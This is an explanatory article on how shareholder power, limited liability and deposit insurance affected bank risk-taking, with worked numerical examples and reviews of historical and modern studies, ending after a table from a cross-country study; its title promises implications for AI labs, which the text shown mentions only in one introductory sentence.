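# Evidence that strong shareholder power increased bank risk-taking before 2008, and what it implies for AI labs

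## Why a bank's owners can gain from risks that others pay for

Shareholder power is the ability of a company's owners to make its managers act in the owners' interest, through votes, board seats, takeover threats or pay. Economists usually favor it because managers who answer to nobody can waste the company's money, but banks look like an exception. Many studies have found that banks whose owners had more power, or whose executives held more of their wealth in bank shares, took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis or lost more during it. Shareholder power might also increase risk-taking at companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, because their investors can lose only what they put in, while a serious accident could do far greater harm to other people.

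Much of the harm from the 2008 crisis fell on people who owned no bank shares. Almost 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2013, costing the national deposit insurance fund about $73 billion, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the government agency that runs the fund. The agency's history of the period also records 8.8 million lost jobs and cites estimates that the crisis cost the US economy a total of $10 trillion to $14 trillion.

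### How a bank is funded

A bank lends and invests mostly other people's money, which comes mainly from depositors but also from bondholders and other lenders. The owners contribute only a small share, called equity or bank capital. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) studied more than 100 American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) and found that capital averaged 6% of assets between 1986 and 1994.

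A bank's losses reduce its capital, which is the owners' money, before they reach its lenders. If a bank has assets of 100, debts of 92 and capital of 8, a 1% fall in the value of its assets wipes out an eighth of the owners' money, and an 8% fall wipes out all of it. Likewise, a 1% rise increases the owners' money by an eighth. This use of borrowed money is called leverage.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, a protection that many American bank shareholders did not fully have before the 1930s. If the assets of this bank fall by 20, the owners lose 8 and others lose the remaining 12. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, stressed that limited liability only moves the risk to the creditors. Moving it can still be sensible. If every shareholder of General Motors were liable for the company's debts, each would have to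 keep track of those debts and of the other shareholders' wealth. It may well be cheaper for the company to pay its lenders a little more interest to carry the risk.

Owners have more reason to gamble with borrowed money when they have little of their own at stake. Jensen and Meckling wrote that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000, because that owner would have a strong incentive to choose projects with an enormous payoff and a small chance of success. If the project failed, the owner would lose at most $10,000 and the lenders would lose the rest. Taking risks whose gains go to the owners and whose losses fall partly on creditors, insurers or taxpayers is called risk-shifting.

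### A worked example

Suppose the bank's owners can invest assets of 100 in one of two ways. The safe choice turns them into 102, while the risky one turns them into 115 or 80 with equal odds. Interest is zero, and a public insurer guarantees all deposits.

| | Equity 8, deposits 92 | Equity 30, deposits 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choice (102) | Owners get 10 | Owners get 32 |
| Risky choice, good outcome (115) | Owners get 23 | Owners get 45 |
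| Risky choice, bad outcome (80) | Owners get 0, insurer pays 12 | Owners get 10, insurer pays 0 |
| Risky choice, on average (97.5) | Owners get 11.5, insurer loses 6 | Owners get 27.5, insurer loses 0 |

The risky choice is a poor investment. It leaves 97.5 on average, which is less than the bank started with and 4.5 less than the safe choice would leave. Owners with 8 of equity still prefer it, because they get 11.5 on average instead of 10. The insurer pays 6 on average, which covers the 4.5 of lost value and leaves the owners 1.5 better off.

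Jensen and Meckling put the same arithmetic in general form. Let V be the total value of the firm, B the value of the creditors' claim and S the value of the shares, with 1 for the safe choice and 2 for the risky one. Then

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂).

The owners gain whenever the transfer from creditors, B₁ − B₂, exceeds the loss in total value, V₁ − V₂. At an insured bank, the transfer comes from the insurer instead.

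Owners with 30 of equity would bear the whole loss themselves. The risky choice would cut their average return from 32 to 27.5, so they choose the safe one. At an equity of 11, both choices give the owners 13 on average. They prefer the safe choice above that level and the risky one below it. Fully protecting the insurer in the bad outcome would take an equity of 20, so capital can lead owners to choose safety even when it is too small to cover the whole loss.

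This reasoning assumes that owners care only about the average payoff. The assumption fits diversified owners best, whom *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2008) defines as those without a large part of their personal wealth in the bank. A family with its whole fortune in the bank might well refuse to trade a certain 10 for a coin toss between 23 and nothing.

### Why lenders do not stop it

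In an ordinary company, lenders anticipate the risk and charge for it. Suppose the 92 came from uninsured lenders who expected the owners to take the risky choice. They would demand a promise of 104, because 104 in the good outcome and 80 in the bad one average to the 92 they lent. The owners would then keep 11 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, or 5.5 on average. If they could have credibly promised to make the safe choice, they could have borrowed at no interest and kept 10. The owners therefore bear the whole 4.5 of wasted value.

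Owners therefore have a reason to restrict their own choices. Jensen and Meckling describe how companies accept loan terms that limit dividends and further borrowing, or pay outside auditors to check the accounts, because lenders then charge them less interest. But a contract that ruled out every dangerous decision would leave the lenders practically running the company. Lenders can also lose if they fix the interest rate and the borrower then unexpectedly turns to riskier business. *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock* (Galai and Masulis, 1976) showed that unanticipated changes in a firm's assets or capital can affect its debt and its shares differently.

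Bank owners face much less of this pressure. An insured depositor gets her money back under either choice, so she has little reason to demand more interest or move her savings. Economists writing on VoxEU, an economic policy research website, add that a bank can raise the risk of its assets quickly and out of sight, so even uninsured lenders struggle to guard against it.

The insurer could in principle charge riskier banks more, as a private lender would. In the example, a fair premium would be 6 for the bank that gambles and nothing for the bank that does not. A flat premium gives the owners no reason to avoid the gamble. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, concluded that fixed-rate insurance encourages excessive risk-taking and cannot survive without regulation.

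### Deposit insurance as an option

A put option gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, whatever it is worth by then. *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) used the mathematics of options to price deposit insurance. Economists still use this approach, and the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* extends it to digital tokens.

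In the example, the insurance works like a put option with a strike price of 92, the amount of insured deposits. The right to sell the assets for 92 is worth nothing when they are worth 102 or 115, but it is worth 12 when they are worth 80, which is what the insurer pays. The option is worth 6 on average if the bank makes the risky choice and nothing if it makes the safe one. Any put gains value as the price of the underlying asset swings more widely, because the holder profits from deep falls and loses nothing from rises. The guarantee is therefore worth more to an insured bank's owners as they take more risk, and less as they add capital.

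Jensen and Meckling had described a leveraged company's shares as a call option, a right to buy at a fixed price, because the owners can buy the firm back from its creditors by repaying the debt. Both descriptions give the same value for the shares. Assets worth 97.5 on average, plus a put worth 6, minus deposits of 92, make 11.5. The economist Paolo Fegatelli objects that Merton's option is part of the owners' limited-liability option, so the value of the shares already includes it. He is right about this example, since the 11.5 includes the 6 and adding it again would count it twice. His objection matters for models of capital rules built on Merton's definition, but it doesn't change the owners' incentive to take risks.

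Just before the crisis, the option that deposit insurance gives bank owners looked cheap. *The Fair Value of the Federal Deposit Insurance Guarantee* (Ruud 2007), a Congressional Budget Office working paper, used 2004 data on 231 listed American banks and bank holding companies to simulate the value of their assets over five years. It assumed that regulators check each bank once a year, and that banks short of capital "gamble for resurrection" by raising the volatility of their assets by 60%. Scaled up to all insured banks, the estimated value of the guarantee was about $4 billion for five years. Premiums were then bringing in about $100 million a year.

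Her paper appeared in November 2007. By the end of 2009, the insurance fund had gone from a record $52.8 billion to minus $20.9 billion, according to the FDIC. That outcome alone does not prove her estimate wrong, because an option price is an average over many possible futures. But the estimate used the strong capital that banks reported in 2004 and a market volatility of 11% a year, so it could not reflect dangers that had yet to show up in accounts or prices.

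Ruud also notes that, unlike the writer of an ordinary put, the insurer can end the contract early, because regulators can close a bank. If regulators could monitor a bank's true condition continuously, they would close it as soon as it became insolvent, and the guarantee would cost almost nothing. In practice, they examine banks at intervals and rely on imperfect valuations.

### Future profits as a restraint

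Despite the temptation that deposit insurance gives owners, American banks caused little trouble for most of its first fifty years. Keeley tried to explain why serious problems began only in the early 1980s. He argued that a bank licence had once been valuable in itself. Regulation shielded banks from competitors, so each could expect years of comfortable profit, which it would lose if it failed.

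The example changes if the bank also has future profits, worth F today, that it would lose by failing. With 8 of equity, the safe choice gives the owners 10 + F, and the risky one gives them 11.5 + F/2 on average, because the bank fails half the time. The safe choice is better for them if F is more than 3, so even modest future profits can deter owners who would gamble if they had only the 8 of equity to lose.

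Economists call F a bank's charter value or franchise value. By the 1980s, almost 100 American banks were failing in an average year, a fifty-year high. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had eroded charter value, and that banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. Keeley (1988) tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 in the working-paper version of *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*.

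Demsetz and colleagues extended the test to 1986–1994, using 938 yearly observations. They measured franchise value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their book value at the start of each year, and risk by how much the bank's share price moved from week to week that year. Each extra percentage point of franchise value was associated with about 3.6% less risk, so a bank with franchise value equal to 5% of its assets was about 18% less risky than a similar bank with none. The safer banks held more capital and spread their loans over more kinds of borrower, but they did not lend less.

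These figures are correlations, and part of the link may be mechanical. When a bank's share price falls, its measured franchise value falls too, and the thinner layer of equity makes the shares more volatile even if the managers have changed nothing. The economists partly allowed for this by comparing banks with equal book capital ratios, which lowered the effect from 3.6% to 2.9%. Another distortion should weaken the measured link. Share prices include the value of the insurance option, which rises with risk, so risky banks' franchise value should look higher than it is.

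The thrifts, savings institutions that specialised in mortgages, lost both restraints. Rising interest rates around 1980 cut the value of their old mortgages, which reduced their capital, and new competition took away their future profits. Demsetz and colleagues describe institutions in this position as having a strong incentive to "go for broke". Many thrifts then used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property, and taxpayers eventually had to rescue the thrifts' insurance fund.

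### Why managers may want less risk than owners

The example so far has assumed that the owners decide, but at a large bank the managers do, and they have more to lose than the value of their shares. If a bank with the same proportions as the example has assets of $100 billion and its chief executive holds 1% of its shares, the risky choice would raise the average value of her holding by $15 million but give her an even chance of losing her job. She will refuse if her position, future pay and reputation are worth more than $30 million to her.

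Jensen and Meckling noted in a footnote that managers may avoid bankruptcy, even against the owners' interest, if they earn more than they could elsewhere, have skills that only their present firm can use, or would struggle to find new work. Diversified shareholders have none of these ties to the firm. Laeven and Levine infer that a regulation such as deposit insurance gives owners, but not necessarily managers who hold few shares, an incentive to take risks.

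Managers of an ordinary company turn down good projects because they would lose their jobs if the projects failed, so shareholders who can overrule them make the company more valuable. At a bank with little capital and insured deposits, the managers' caution protects the insurer. Independent boards, the threat of takeover and pay in shares usually count as good governance, and all bring managers' choices closer to those of the owners. If the owners gain from risk-shifting, these measures can increase risk. The economists on VoxEU note that banks in active takeover markets run at lower cost, but warn that stronger shareholders may make banks less safe.

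The argument gives a clear prediction only when managers are more cautious than owners. A manager with a large block of shares or options may want as much risk as any owner, and one whose bonus depends on this year's profit may want more. Some owners are also cautious. A family with all its wealth in one bank has good reason to be careful, as do the owners of a bank with plenty of capital or good profit prospects. Laeven and Levine therefore predict only that, other things equal, banks with powerful, diversified owners should take more risk than banks where managers with few shares have more power than the owners.

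### How researchers measure bank risk

To test such a prediction, researchers need a number for risk. Many use the z-score, which counts how many standard deviations (the usual measure of how much a figure varies) a bank's return would have to fall below its average to wipe out its capital:

z = (return on assets + capital ratio) / standard deviation of the return on assets.

A bank that earns 1% on its assets, holds capital of 7% and has a standard deviation of returns of 0.5% has a z-score of (1% + 7%) / 0.5% = 16. A higher score means a safer bank. The score falls to 8 if the standard deviation doubles to 1%, and also if capital drops to 3%, so we can't tell from a low score alone whether a bank holds risky assets or has borrowed a lot. The risky choice in the example has an average return of −2.5% and a standard deviation of 17.5%, so its z-score is about 0.3 with 8 of equity and about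 1.6 with 30.

The z-score is useful for ranking banks, but a score of 16 should not be read as a probability of failure. If bank profits followed a bell curve, a fall of 16 standard deviations would never happen in the life of the universe, yet banks with respectable scores do fail. Without that assumption, one can say only that the chance of such a fall is at most 1 in 256. The score also depends on the years it covers, which were 1996 to 2001 in Laeven and Levine's study. A bank that accumulates bad mortgages during a boom reports steady profits and scores well until the boom ends.

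Distance to default relies on share prices, which react faster than accounts. It measures the gap between the market value of a bank's assets and its debts, in standard deviations of the asset value. In its simplest form,

distance to default = (value of assets − debts) / (value of assets × volatility).

With assets worth 100, debts of 92 and a volatility of 4% a year, the distance to default is 2. But nobody can look up the market value of a bank's loans. *Pricing Risk-Adjusted Deposit Insurance* (Ronn and Verma, 1986) estimates the value of a bank's assets by treating its shares as a call option on them. The option formulas give two equations that link the observable price and volatility of the shares to the two unknowns, the value and volatility of the assets. The result is only as good as the market's judgement, and it makes a bank look safer than it is if shareholders expect the government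 to step in.

### More risk, excessive risk and poor crisis returns

On both measures, more risk means a wider spread of outcomes or a greater chance of failure. More risk can be worth taking. Suppose the good outcome of the risky choice were 130 instead of 115. The average result would be 105, better than the 102 from playing safe. The insurer would still lose 6 on average, but owners and insurer together would gain 3. Laeven and Levine say their framework does not cover what level of risk would be best.

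Risk is excessive when its expected costs to everyone, including people outside the bank, exceed its expected benefits. If each failure also cost 10 to people who neither own the bank nor deal with it, the average gain of 3 would become an average loss of 2, and a gamble that looked sound from inside the bank would be excessive. An article from the San Francisco Fed warned that deposit insurance may push banks to take excessive risks unless the insurer closes failing banks before their capital is gone. An International Monetary Fund economist, also writing on VoxEU, traces the problem to limited liability.

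Poor returns in a crisis measure something different, which is how shareholders fared in one bad episode. If a bank took the sound gamble and ended up with 80, its owners would have lost everything. If they had put up 30, they would have lost two-thirds of it and the insurer would have paid nothing. Shareholders in a reckless bank that the government rescued might have lost a smaller proportion. Worse share returns in 2007 and 2008 at banks with strong owners are therefore not enough to show that those owners had been gambling at other people's expense. Researchers also need evidence from lending before the crisis or from failures and rescues.

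## Banks whose owners were liable for losses, 1860s to 1933

The United States had no federal deposit insurance before 1934, and most American bank shareholders could lose more than they had invested. Under a rule called double liability, the shareholders of a failed bank had to pay up to the par (face) value of their shares to help repay depositors and other creditors. The holder of a $100 share could lose the $100 and then owe another $100. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* also describes triple liability, which raised the extra charge to $200, and unlimited liability, which made shareholders cover all the unpaid debt. Economists call the ordinary rule, with no extra charge, single liability.

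By 1830, most states had limited the liability of shareholders in other companies, but many increased it for bank shareholders later in the century. In 1864, Congress set up a system of federally chartered and supervised national banks and imposed double liability on all their shareholders. According to *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021), Senator Sherman, one of the system's architects, wanted the rule to "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations". The states chartered and supervised the remaining banks. Thirty-nine states adopted double liability, 32 of them before they had a banking department, perhaps because the rule was cheaper than paying examiners. Nine states still had single liability in 1928, so researchers can compare banks under the two rules.

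### How the rule changes the gamble

In the earlier example, the owners of a bank with 8 of equity preferred a coin toss that paid either 23 or nothing over a certain 10. If they must pay a further 8 when the bank fails, the coin toss brings either a gain of 23 or a loss of 8. That averages 7.5, so they prefer the certain 10.

Any charge above 3 would change their minds. A charge of 4, for example, would lower the average to 9.5, which is less than 10. This threshold matters because the par value of a bank's shares was usually less than its total capital, which also included retained profits. At state banks in the 1920s, par value was about half of total capital.

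Double liability, like more capital, gives owners a reason for caution, but it doesn't absorb losses before a bank fails. If assets of 100 lose 12 of their value, a bank with capital of 16 has 4 left, while a bank with capital of 8 has failed, whatever its shareholders then owe. Aldunate and colleagues point out that this makes double liability useful for research. Banks with more capital may fail less often because they have a larger cushion or because they are managed more carefully. Double liability adds no cushion, so a lower failure rate under it is better evidence that people behaved differently.

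Those people include the depositors, who were uninsured and so had good reason to watch their bank. In the bad outcome of the example, they lose 12 under single liability but only 4 if the owners pay their extra 8. Double liability might therefore lead depositors to watch their bank less closely or let it borrow more. A bank with single liability might also hold more capital to reassure them. In principle, these reactions could cancel the effect on the owners.

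### Bankers with their own wealth at stake

Calomiris and Carlson (2016), in *Corporate Governance and Risk Management at Unprotected Banks*, studied national banks in the 1890s and found that banks whose managers owned larger stakes had lower default risk. Many studies of modern banks report the opposite. A manager with a large stake in a bank with uninsured depositors and double liability had a lot to lose if it failed. But every national bank had double liability, so comparing them cannot separate its effect from the effect of managers having most of their wealth in one bank. Cautious people may also have chosen to own more of the banks they ran.

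Changes in marriage law allow a more direct test. Traditionally, much of a wife's property passed to her husband when they married, and his creditors could take it. In the nineteenth century, states passed laws that let married women keep their own property. A banker who married after such a law therefore stood to lose less of his household's wealth than one who married before it.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares New England banks between 1867 and 1880 by whether their managers had married before or after a law that reduced the liability of newly married bankers. Banks whose managers had married after the law had higher leverage, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to recognize losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Men who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age. But the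 effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which a general difference between the groups would not easily explain.

Caution can do harm if it keeps banks from financing good but risky projects. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, a research summary published by the Cato Institute, the three economists looked for this harm among about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census. They examined the use of steam power, then a new technology that needed a large investment up front. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use it, but it made no difference whether local bank presidents had married before or after a law that shielded wives' property from their husbands' creditors. The test covers one technology in one region, so it can't rule out harm in other industries or places.

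### Comparing states with different rules

*The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) used data from 1900 to 1915 on 84 listed state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri. Shareholders in Missouri could lose only their investment, while each shareholder in California was also liable for a proportional share of all the bank's unpaid debt. Banks under stricter liability rules had less volatile shares and assets, and held a smaller proportion of risky assets. They were also less likely to increase their holdings of risky assets after their net worth fell, which is when owners with limited liability have the most reason to gamble. Because the study covered only three states, any other difference between California and Missouri could have affected the results.

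Aldunate and colleagues dealt with this problem by forming eight pairs of neighboring states. They followed around 4,200 state-chartered banks in six states with single liability and six with double liability, from the end of 1928 to February 1933. They chose pairs in which both sides belonged to the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks responded very differently to the crisis. Both sides also had similar failure rates among national banks, a sign that the Depression had hit them about equally hard. Within each pair, the economists kept only banks of similar size.

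A bank counted as distressed if it closed, sold itself to another bank, or had to raise new capital to replace losses. Most of the sales were rescues, and in 84% of the deals with available data, the two banks wrote down capital.

| Outcome by February 1933 | Difference under single liability | Relative to double liability |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired by another bank | +5.9 percentage points | 69% more |
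| Closed permanently | +3.1 points | 20% more |
| Raised capital to replace losses | +0.7 points | 33% more |
| Closed temporarily | −0.9 points | 27% fewer |
| Any form of distress | +8.4 points | 29% more |

About 37% of the banks with single liability got into trouble, compared with just under 29% of the others. If the rule made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. The economists also used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to adjust for local conditions. This raised the estimated gap to 10 points but made it less certain, as a gap that large would appear by chance about 10% of the time if the rule made no difference. The sample has thousands of banks, but the liability rule varied only between its 12 states.

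States also differed in other banking rules, including those on reserves, capital, property loans and branches. Aldunate and colleagues read the state laws and found that none of these rules was systematically looser in single-liability states. Adjusting for all of them at once reduced the gap from 8.4 to 6.3 points. The economists attributed the reduction to using five extra variables to describe 12 states, but other regulations could also explain part of the gap.

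The gap remained among banks with too little capital to qualify for a national charter, which is evidence against the possibility that it arose because risky banks chose state charters to escape double liability. The gap also did not depend on Federal Reserve membership or on how rural a bank's county was.

It is less clear what the banks with single liability did differently. In 1928 they had about as much leverage and cash as the others, so the economists infer that they had made riskier loans, or that they took bigger risks after their first losses. Reports on closed banks support this, since unpaid loans accounted for far more of the additional closures than runs by depositors did. But nobody could observe the riskier lending directly. Several states published only a single figure for all of a bank's loans and securities.

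### Where the results conflict

Grossman (2001) concluded in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability in widespread crises. His state-level data for 1892 to 1930 show more failures under single liability in normal times but fewer during crises, particularly in 1930. The crisis result is hard to reconcile with the finding for the Depression. Goodspeed (2019), by contrast, found that American banks with single liability before 1863 were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837 but slightly less likely to fail in calm years, although the difference in calm years could easily be chance.

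Two studies of the Depression also conflict with the findings of Aldunate and colleagues. Mitchener (2005) found no significant link between shareholder liability and bank closures in county data for 1929 to 1933. Calomiris and Wilson (2004) studied about 40 listed New York City banks in the same years and found that limited liability was associated with less volatile assets.

Regional shocks are a more plausible explanation for the conflict with Grossman than differences in bank size. Small banks failed most often, and in the 12 states that Aldunate and colleagues studied, state banks under double liability were on average four times as large as those under single liability before matching. A comparison that ignored size should therefore have made double liability look better than it was. Banking panics were often local, and the farm depression of the 1920s had already weakened many rural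 banks, so state averages mix these shocks with the effect of the liability rule. Comparing similar banks in neighboring states removes much of the shocks' effect, which makes the 2021 study the better guide to the Depression, though not necessarily to other crises.

Economists also disagree about why depositors withdrew their money. Some found that banks with less shareholder liability lost more deposits in the Panic of 1893 and the Great Depression, and took this as evidence that depositors watched those banks more closely. Aldunate and colleagues think depositors were leaving weaker banks. Both could be true, but banks with single liability failed more often, which suggests that monitoring by depositors did not fully offset the owners' greater incentive to take risks.

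### Could shareholders escape by selling?

A shareholder who saw trouble coming could try to sell their shares to someone who could not pay the charge. Martin Van Buren, a governor of New York and later president, worried that double liability would attract shareholders of "low character". If the only people willing to own bank shares had little wealth, the threat of a charge would not make them careful.

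The law guarded against some of this evasion. People who sold their shares after a bank got into trouble remained liable. In some states, sellers remained liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay, even if the bank had still been open at the time of the sale. Macey and Miller (1992), two legal scholars, reported that the authorities enforced the charge strictly and that courts widely upheld it. Successful evasion would in any case have made the two groups of banks more alike, so it cannot explain why banks with double liability failed less often.

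A more serious difficulty is that a typical bank then had few owners, who were close to its business. Banks were small and local, and each director had to own a minimum number of shares. In a summary also titled *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate (2021) notes that managers were typically large shareholders themselves. He and his co-authors suspect that double liability worked mainly by exposing directors and managers to larger personal losses. If so, we can learn little from the results about whether thousands of small shareholders would restrain a bank they do not run. The results are better evidence for making decision-makers pay when a bank fails, for example by holding back part of their salaries for several years.

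### Why double liability ended

More than a third of the commercial banks that existed in 1929 had disappeared by the end of the Depression. Many of their shareholders received demands for payment when they were already short of money. Some had to find buyers for property that was hard to sell, so creditors often waited a long time to be paid. Many shareholders had played no part in running the bank and resented paying for its failure. They formed a political movement against shareholder liability.

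Federal deposit insurance gave lawmakers a less painful way to protect savers and, with closer supervision, seemed to make double liability unnecessary. They began to repeal the rule soon after 1933. Macey and Miller consider the repeal a political decision and an economic mistake, and the results for the Depression partly support them. But double liability had not prevented the crisis, since more than a quarter of the banks subject to it in the matched states still got into trouble. It also repaid depositors late and only in part. Deposit insurance protects savers much better but removes their reason to watch their bank. After the repeal, bank owners also no longer faced an extra charge if their bank failed.

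### Investment banks after 1970

Personal liability lasted longer at investment banks, which help companies sell new shares and bonds. The bank typically buys these securities at a fixed price and resells them to investors, so it loses money if they sell for less. Many investment banks were partnerships, whose managing partners were personally liable for all the firm's debts. These firms began to adopt limited liability in the 1970s, after the New York Stock Exchange opened its membership to public corporations. When Bear Stearns prepared to list its shares in 1985, one analyst regretted the change because partners were "putting their own money where their mouths are".

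*Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital* (Diao, Golubov and Pandes, 2026) compares banks that switched to limited liability with similar banks that kept their legal form. After switching, banks took on younger companies, more technology companies and companies with more volatile shares. The average credit rating of their bond clients fell by about one notch. Banks that listed their shares without changing the partners' liability did not show this pattern, which suggests that liability mattered more than the listing.

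The additional risk was not clearly excessive. The banks did not shorten the time they spent examining a company before selling its shares, and their new clients were no more likely to perform badly in the long run. But some existing clients suffered. Their share prices fell by 0.4% on average when their bank announced the change, and smaller companies and those that had sold shares through the bank later cut their investment by 12% to 14%.

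The banks chose when to change, so the comparison cannot prove that limited liability caused the shift. Diao and colleagues argue that it probably did, because most of the banks changed form to raise capital for trading, a separate business from selling new securities. But a bank that wants to trade more may already be more willing to take risks, which could also affect its choice of clients.

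## The first tests of owner power in modern banks, 1990 to 2009

By the 1980s, American bank owners had limited liability and their banks' depositors were insured, and economists began to test whether banks took more risk when owners had more influence over managers.

Saunders, Strock and Travlos (1990), in *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, compared American banks controlled by shareholders with banks controlled by managers. They expected shareholder-controlled banks to take more risk, and the gap to widen when deregulation gave banks more freedom. Between 1979 and 1982, a period of relative deregulation, the shareholder-controlled banks did take significantly more risk.

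*Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997) reports that a 1990 study found more firm-specific risk at banks whose officers and directors held more of the shares. National banks in the 1890s showed the opposite pattern. That was before deposit insurance and the end of double liability, although banking had changed in many other ways too.

Risk can also affect ownership. In an unpredictable business it is harder to tell whether managers are doing well, so a large shareholder gains more by watching them closely. Demsetz and colleagues warn that banks in risky regions might therefore attract concentrated owners, which would make owners look more responsible for risk than they are. This problem affects every study that compares banks with different owners.

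### Savings institutions that acquired shareholders

Savings institutions, or thrifts, offered a sharper contrast because some had no shareholders. A mutual thrift formally belongs to its depositors, while a stock thrift belongs to shareholders. Many mutuals converted to stock ownership in the 1980s, so economists could compare the same institution before and after it acquired shareholders.

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, expected stock thrifts to take more risk than mutuals because an investor can buy their shares without holding deposits. In a mutual, the depositors are also the owners. Each has only a tiny claim on the profits and so little reason to press the managers for more risk, although insured depositors could in theory gain from a gamble at the insurer's expense. Esty found that stock thrifts had more variable profits than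 mutuals between 1982 and 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership also invested more in risky assets afterwards, and their profits became more variable.

In a companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, Esty followed two thrifts from 1983 to 1988 that had been similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after converting to stock ownership. It eventually failed, but made significant payouts to its controlling shareholders. Two thrifts cannot establish a general pattern, but the case shows how owners can profit from an institution that fails.

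The before-and-after comparison removes lasting differences between thrifts, such as their location, but not differences in their plans. A thrift that intends to expand into commercial property may convert to raise the money, and the plan would then explain both the new shareholders and the new risk.

Simons (1992), in *Mutual-to-Stock Conversions by New England Savings Banks*, found that thrifts that converted to stock ownership took greater risks, lost more and failed more often than mutuals, even though the conversions had left them with a great deal of capital. The simple theory does not predict this result, because owners with that much capital should prefer safety.

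Shareholders may have wanted higher profits and accepted the risk that came with them. Simons cites the economist Masulis, who argued that managers of mutuals choose safer but less profitable investments, and that conversion brings their incentives closer to those of shareholders. If so, some of the new lending might have looked worthwhile until New England's property market slumped. The thrift studies are therefore better evidence that shareholders increase risk than that they do so to exploit the insurer.

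### Managers who gambled to keep their jobs

Gorton and Rosen (1992) argued in *Corporate Control, Portfolio Choice, and the Decline of Banking* that the number of bank failures grew in the 1980s because managers were taking risks their shareholders did not want. Keeley, who also thought banking was in decline, had blamed owners with fewer future profits to lose.

In their model, the manager chooses between safe and risky loans and knows how good her lending opportunities are. Shareholders see which loans she makes but not how good her opportunities are. They can keep her, replace her or take their money out of banking. In a healthy industry, a cautious manager usually keeps her job. In a declining one, most managers have few good loans to make, and caution no longer protects their jobs. A manager with poor opportunities may then make risky loans to look like a manager with good ones. Deposit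 insurance helps her, because the bank can keep raising money even when it has few good loans to make.

The model predicts that risk first rises and then falls as managers own more of the bank. Managers with a moderate stake can resist outside shareholders but bear too little of the losses to deter them from risky lending, while those with a large stake lose heavily if the loans go bad. Gorton and Rosen found this pattern among large American bank holding companies and concluded that conflicts between managers and shareholders mattered more than the incentive to exploit deposit insurance.

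If Gorton and Rosen are right, stronger outside shareholders would have made these banks safer. But they studied only adequately capitalized banks. They acknowledge that when a bank's equity is worth little enough, managers who own shares and outside shareholders want the same thing, so their explanation no longer applies. We can therefore learn little from their result about the banks whose owners had the strongest reason to gamble.

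Demsetz and colleagues tested how owners' influence and a bank's future profits together affect its risk. They followed 367 American bank holding companies between 1991 and 1995, using the same share-price measure of risk as in their 1996 study. If a bank's future profits are valuable enough, its owners want safety just as cautious managers do, so it should matter little which group has more power.

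The results fit that prediction. Among banks with below-median franchise value, those whose insiders held some shares took about 20% more risk than those whose insiders held none. Insider holdings made no clear difference at banks with higher franchise value. The size of the holding mattered less than whether insiders held any shares. Risk fell again at banks with low franchise value whose insiders held more than 40%, as Gorton and Rosen would expect, but this fall was no longer statistically clear once the economists excluded banks with assets below $250 million.

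Only about 4% of the sample had both low franchise value and no insider holdings. Most of these banks gave their insiders a stake within a year, and the banks' risk then increased. The economists concluded that American banks quickly corrected managers' excessive caution. If so, most low-value banks were already taking about as much risk as their owners wanted, and comparing them would reveal little about owners' influence. The study covered a calm period, and the economists warn that the results might not apply equally to the 1980s.

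### Tracing the owners of banks in 48 countries

Laeven and Levine extended the test beyond the United States, using data on up to 296 banks in 48 countries. They took the ten largest listed banks in each country where that many existed. These banks held more than 80% of banking assets in the average country. The study appeared as a working paper in June 2008 and in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2009.

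Many banks belonged to other companies, so Laeven and Levine traced ownership in 2001 through chains of firms to the ultimate owner. Suppose a family owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a bank. The family controls 50% of the bank's votes, but its cash-flow rights, meaning its share of the bank's profits, are only 60% × 50% = 30%. Laeven and Levine focused on cash-flow rights because these determine how much an owner gains when a risk pays off.

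A bank counted as widely held if nobody controlled at least 10% of its votes, and the largest owner's cash-flow rights at such a bank counted as zero. In the average country, 71% of the banks had a large owner. The state was the large owner of almost a fifth of the banks.

Laeven and Levine measured risk mainly by the z-score for 1996 to 2001, where a higher score means a safer bank. They used its natural logarithm because a few banks had extremely high scores. A one-standard-deviation increase (28 percentage points) in the largest owner's cash-flow rights lowered the log score by 0.42, which would reduce a z-score of 16 to about 10.5.

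The size of the drop varied considerably with the method. The last column of this table shows the drop that each estimate implies for the same increase in cash-flow rights.

| Method | Banks | Countries | A z-score of 16 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 268 | 46 | 10.5 |
| Only banks in the same country compared | 268 | 46 | 13.4 |
| Many bank and country traits held equal | 209 | 37 | 12.3 |
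| Risk measured in 2002–2004 | 192 | 39 | 13.3 |
| Ownership predicted from other banks in the country | 265 | 43 | 6.7 |

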